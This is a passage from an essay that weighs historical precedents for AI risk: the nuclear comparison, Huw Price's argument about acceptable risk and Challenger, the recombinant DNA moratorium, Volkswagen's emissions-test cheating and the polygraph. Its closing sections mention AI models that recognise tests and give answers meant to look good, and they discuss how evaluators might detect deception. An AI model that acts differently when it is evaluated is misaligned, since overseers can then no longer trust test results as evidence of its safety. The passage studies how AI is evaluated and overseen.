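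Hatz's method also somewhat favours her conclusion. She included only works that drew on the nuclear case to make recommendations about AI, so her review would miss writers who considered the comparison and dropped it. And if policies count as lessons whether or not they transfer, it is hard to see what could show that the comparison was useless. Most of the works she reviewed are about how to control AI, and nobody after 1945 needed persuading that nuclear weapons were dangerous, so these works offer little help in judging whether the AI danger is real.

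The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather would damage its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of one in 100,000 per launch, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, roughly one in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk to the whole species.

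Scientists have sometimes set limits of this kind. According to AI Impacts, Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, reportedly would have stopped work if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had exceeded about three in a million. The physicist Adrian Kent thought collider physicists were too relaxed about risk. He pointed out that a two in 100 million chance of killing about six billion people amounts to 120 expected deaths. In 2023 the median AI researcher put the risk from AI at 5% or 10%, thousands of times Compton's limit.

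Price's rule is sound as a guide to action. He notes that experts' estimates for AI are far from tiny, in answer to the objection that the rule would let tiny imagined risks forbid everything. But *Challenger* is famous because the warning was right, and mistaken warnings before successful launches rarely become case studies. The rule also concerns who should have to prove their case, which is separate from whether the danger exists. If authorities raised the standard of proof without a test that could meet it, they would repeat the Philippine court's mistake over Golden Rice.

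### Whether AI is too different from all of them

There is a reasonable argument that none of these precedents is much use, mainly because of the speed of AI development, the number of developers and the possibility that the hazard itself will adapt to tests.

AI develops quickly, which leaves less time to correct mistakes. The decisive feeding trial of NK603 maize lasted two years, and the maize was still the same product at the end. If an AI model went through an equally careful two-year trial, the company would have replaced it long before the results came out. Makrehchi adds that models spread easily once someone releases their weights, whereas a nuclear programme needs rare materials and large plants.

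The number of developers affects both how easily a technology can be paused and how easily one firm can control the evidence about its risks. The 1974 moratorium held partly because the researchers were a small community that largely depended on the same few funders. Competing AI companies in the United States and China would be much harder to persuade to pause voluntarily, and one company's restraint does little if its rivals carry on. However, it is also harder for any one of them to control the evidence as the Ethyl Corporation did, because a rival or an academic team may find the fault first.

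The deepest difference between AI and the past cases is that AI models can adapt to tests. Some have already recognised tests and chosen the answer that would look good, so passing a test may be almost no evidence that a model is safe. A CFC molecule reacts the same way whether or not an instrument is measuring it. Weeds did evolve resistance to glyphosate, but the resistance was visible because they survived in sprayed fields.

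Technology that behaves differently when tested has partial precedents. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. The parallel with AI is only partial because engineers designed that deception, and its purpose was easy to understand once people looked. Evaluators can still use the same method on AI by comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use.

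The polygraph is a closer precedent for some AI monitoring than Aidinoff and Kaiser suggest. Its operators tried to detect lying from bodily signs in people who knew they were being tested. A court excluded its results in the 1920s because scientists did not generally accept the method, yet by 1983 American employers outside the federal government were using more than a million tests a year. Developers who try to detect deception from a model's internal activity could make the same mistake if they rely on a method because it is available, before anyone has shown how often it fails.

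AI researchers also have advantages that polygraph operators never had. They can copy a model, run it thousands of times under slightly different conditions, change the information it has about its graders, and examine every number inside it, although they understand only part of what they find. Toxicologists could not do this with children who had swallowed lead dust. AI's unusual features therefore make some tests less trustworthy and others newly possible, but they do not show that the danger is greater or smaller than the precedents suggest. Anyone who rejects the precedents because AI is different must also reject the reassuring ones, including the many scares that came to nothing.
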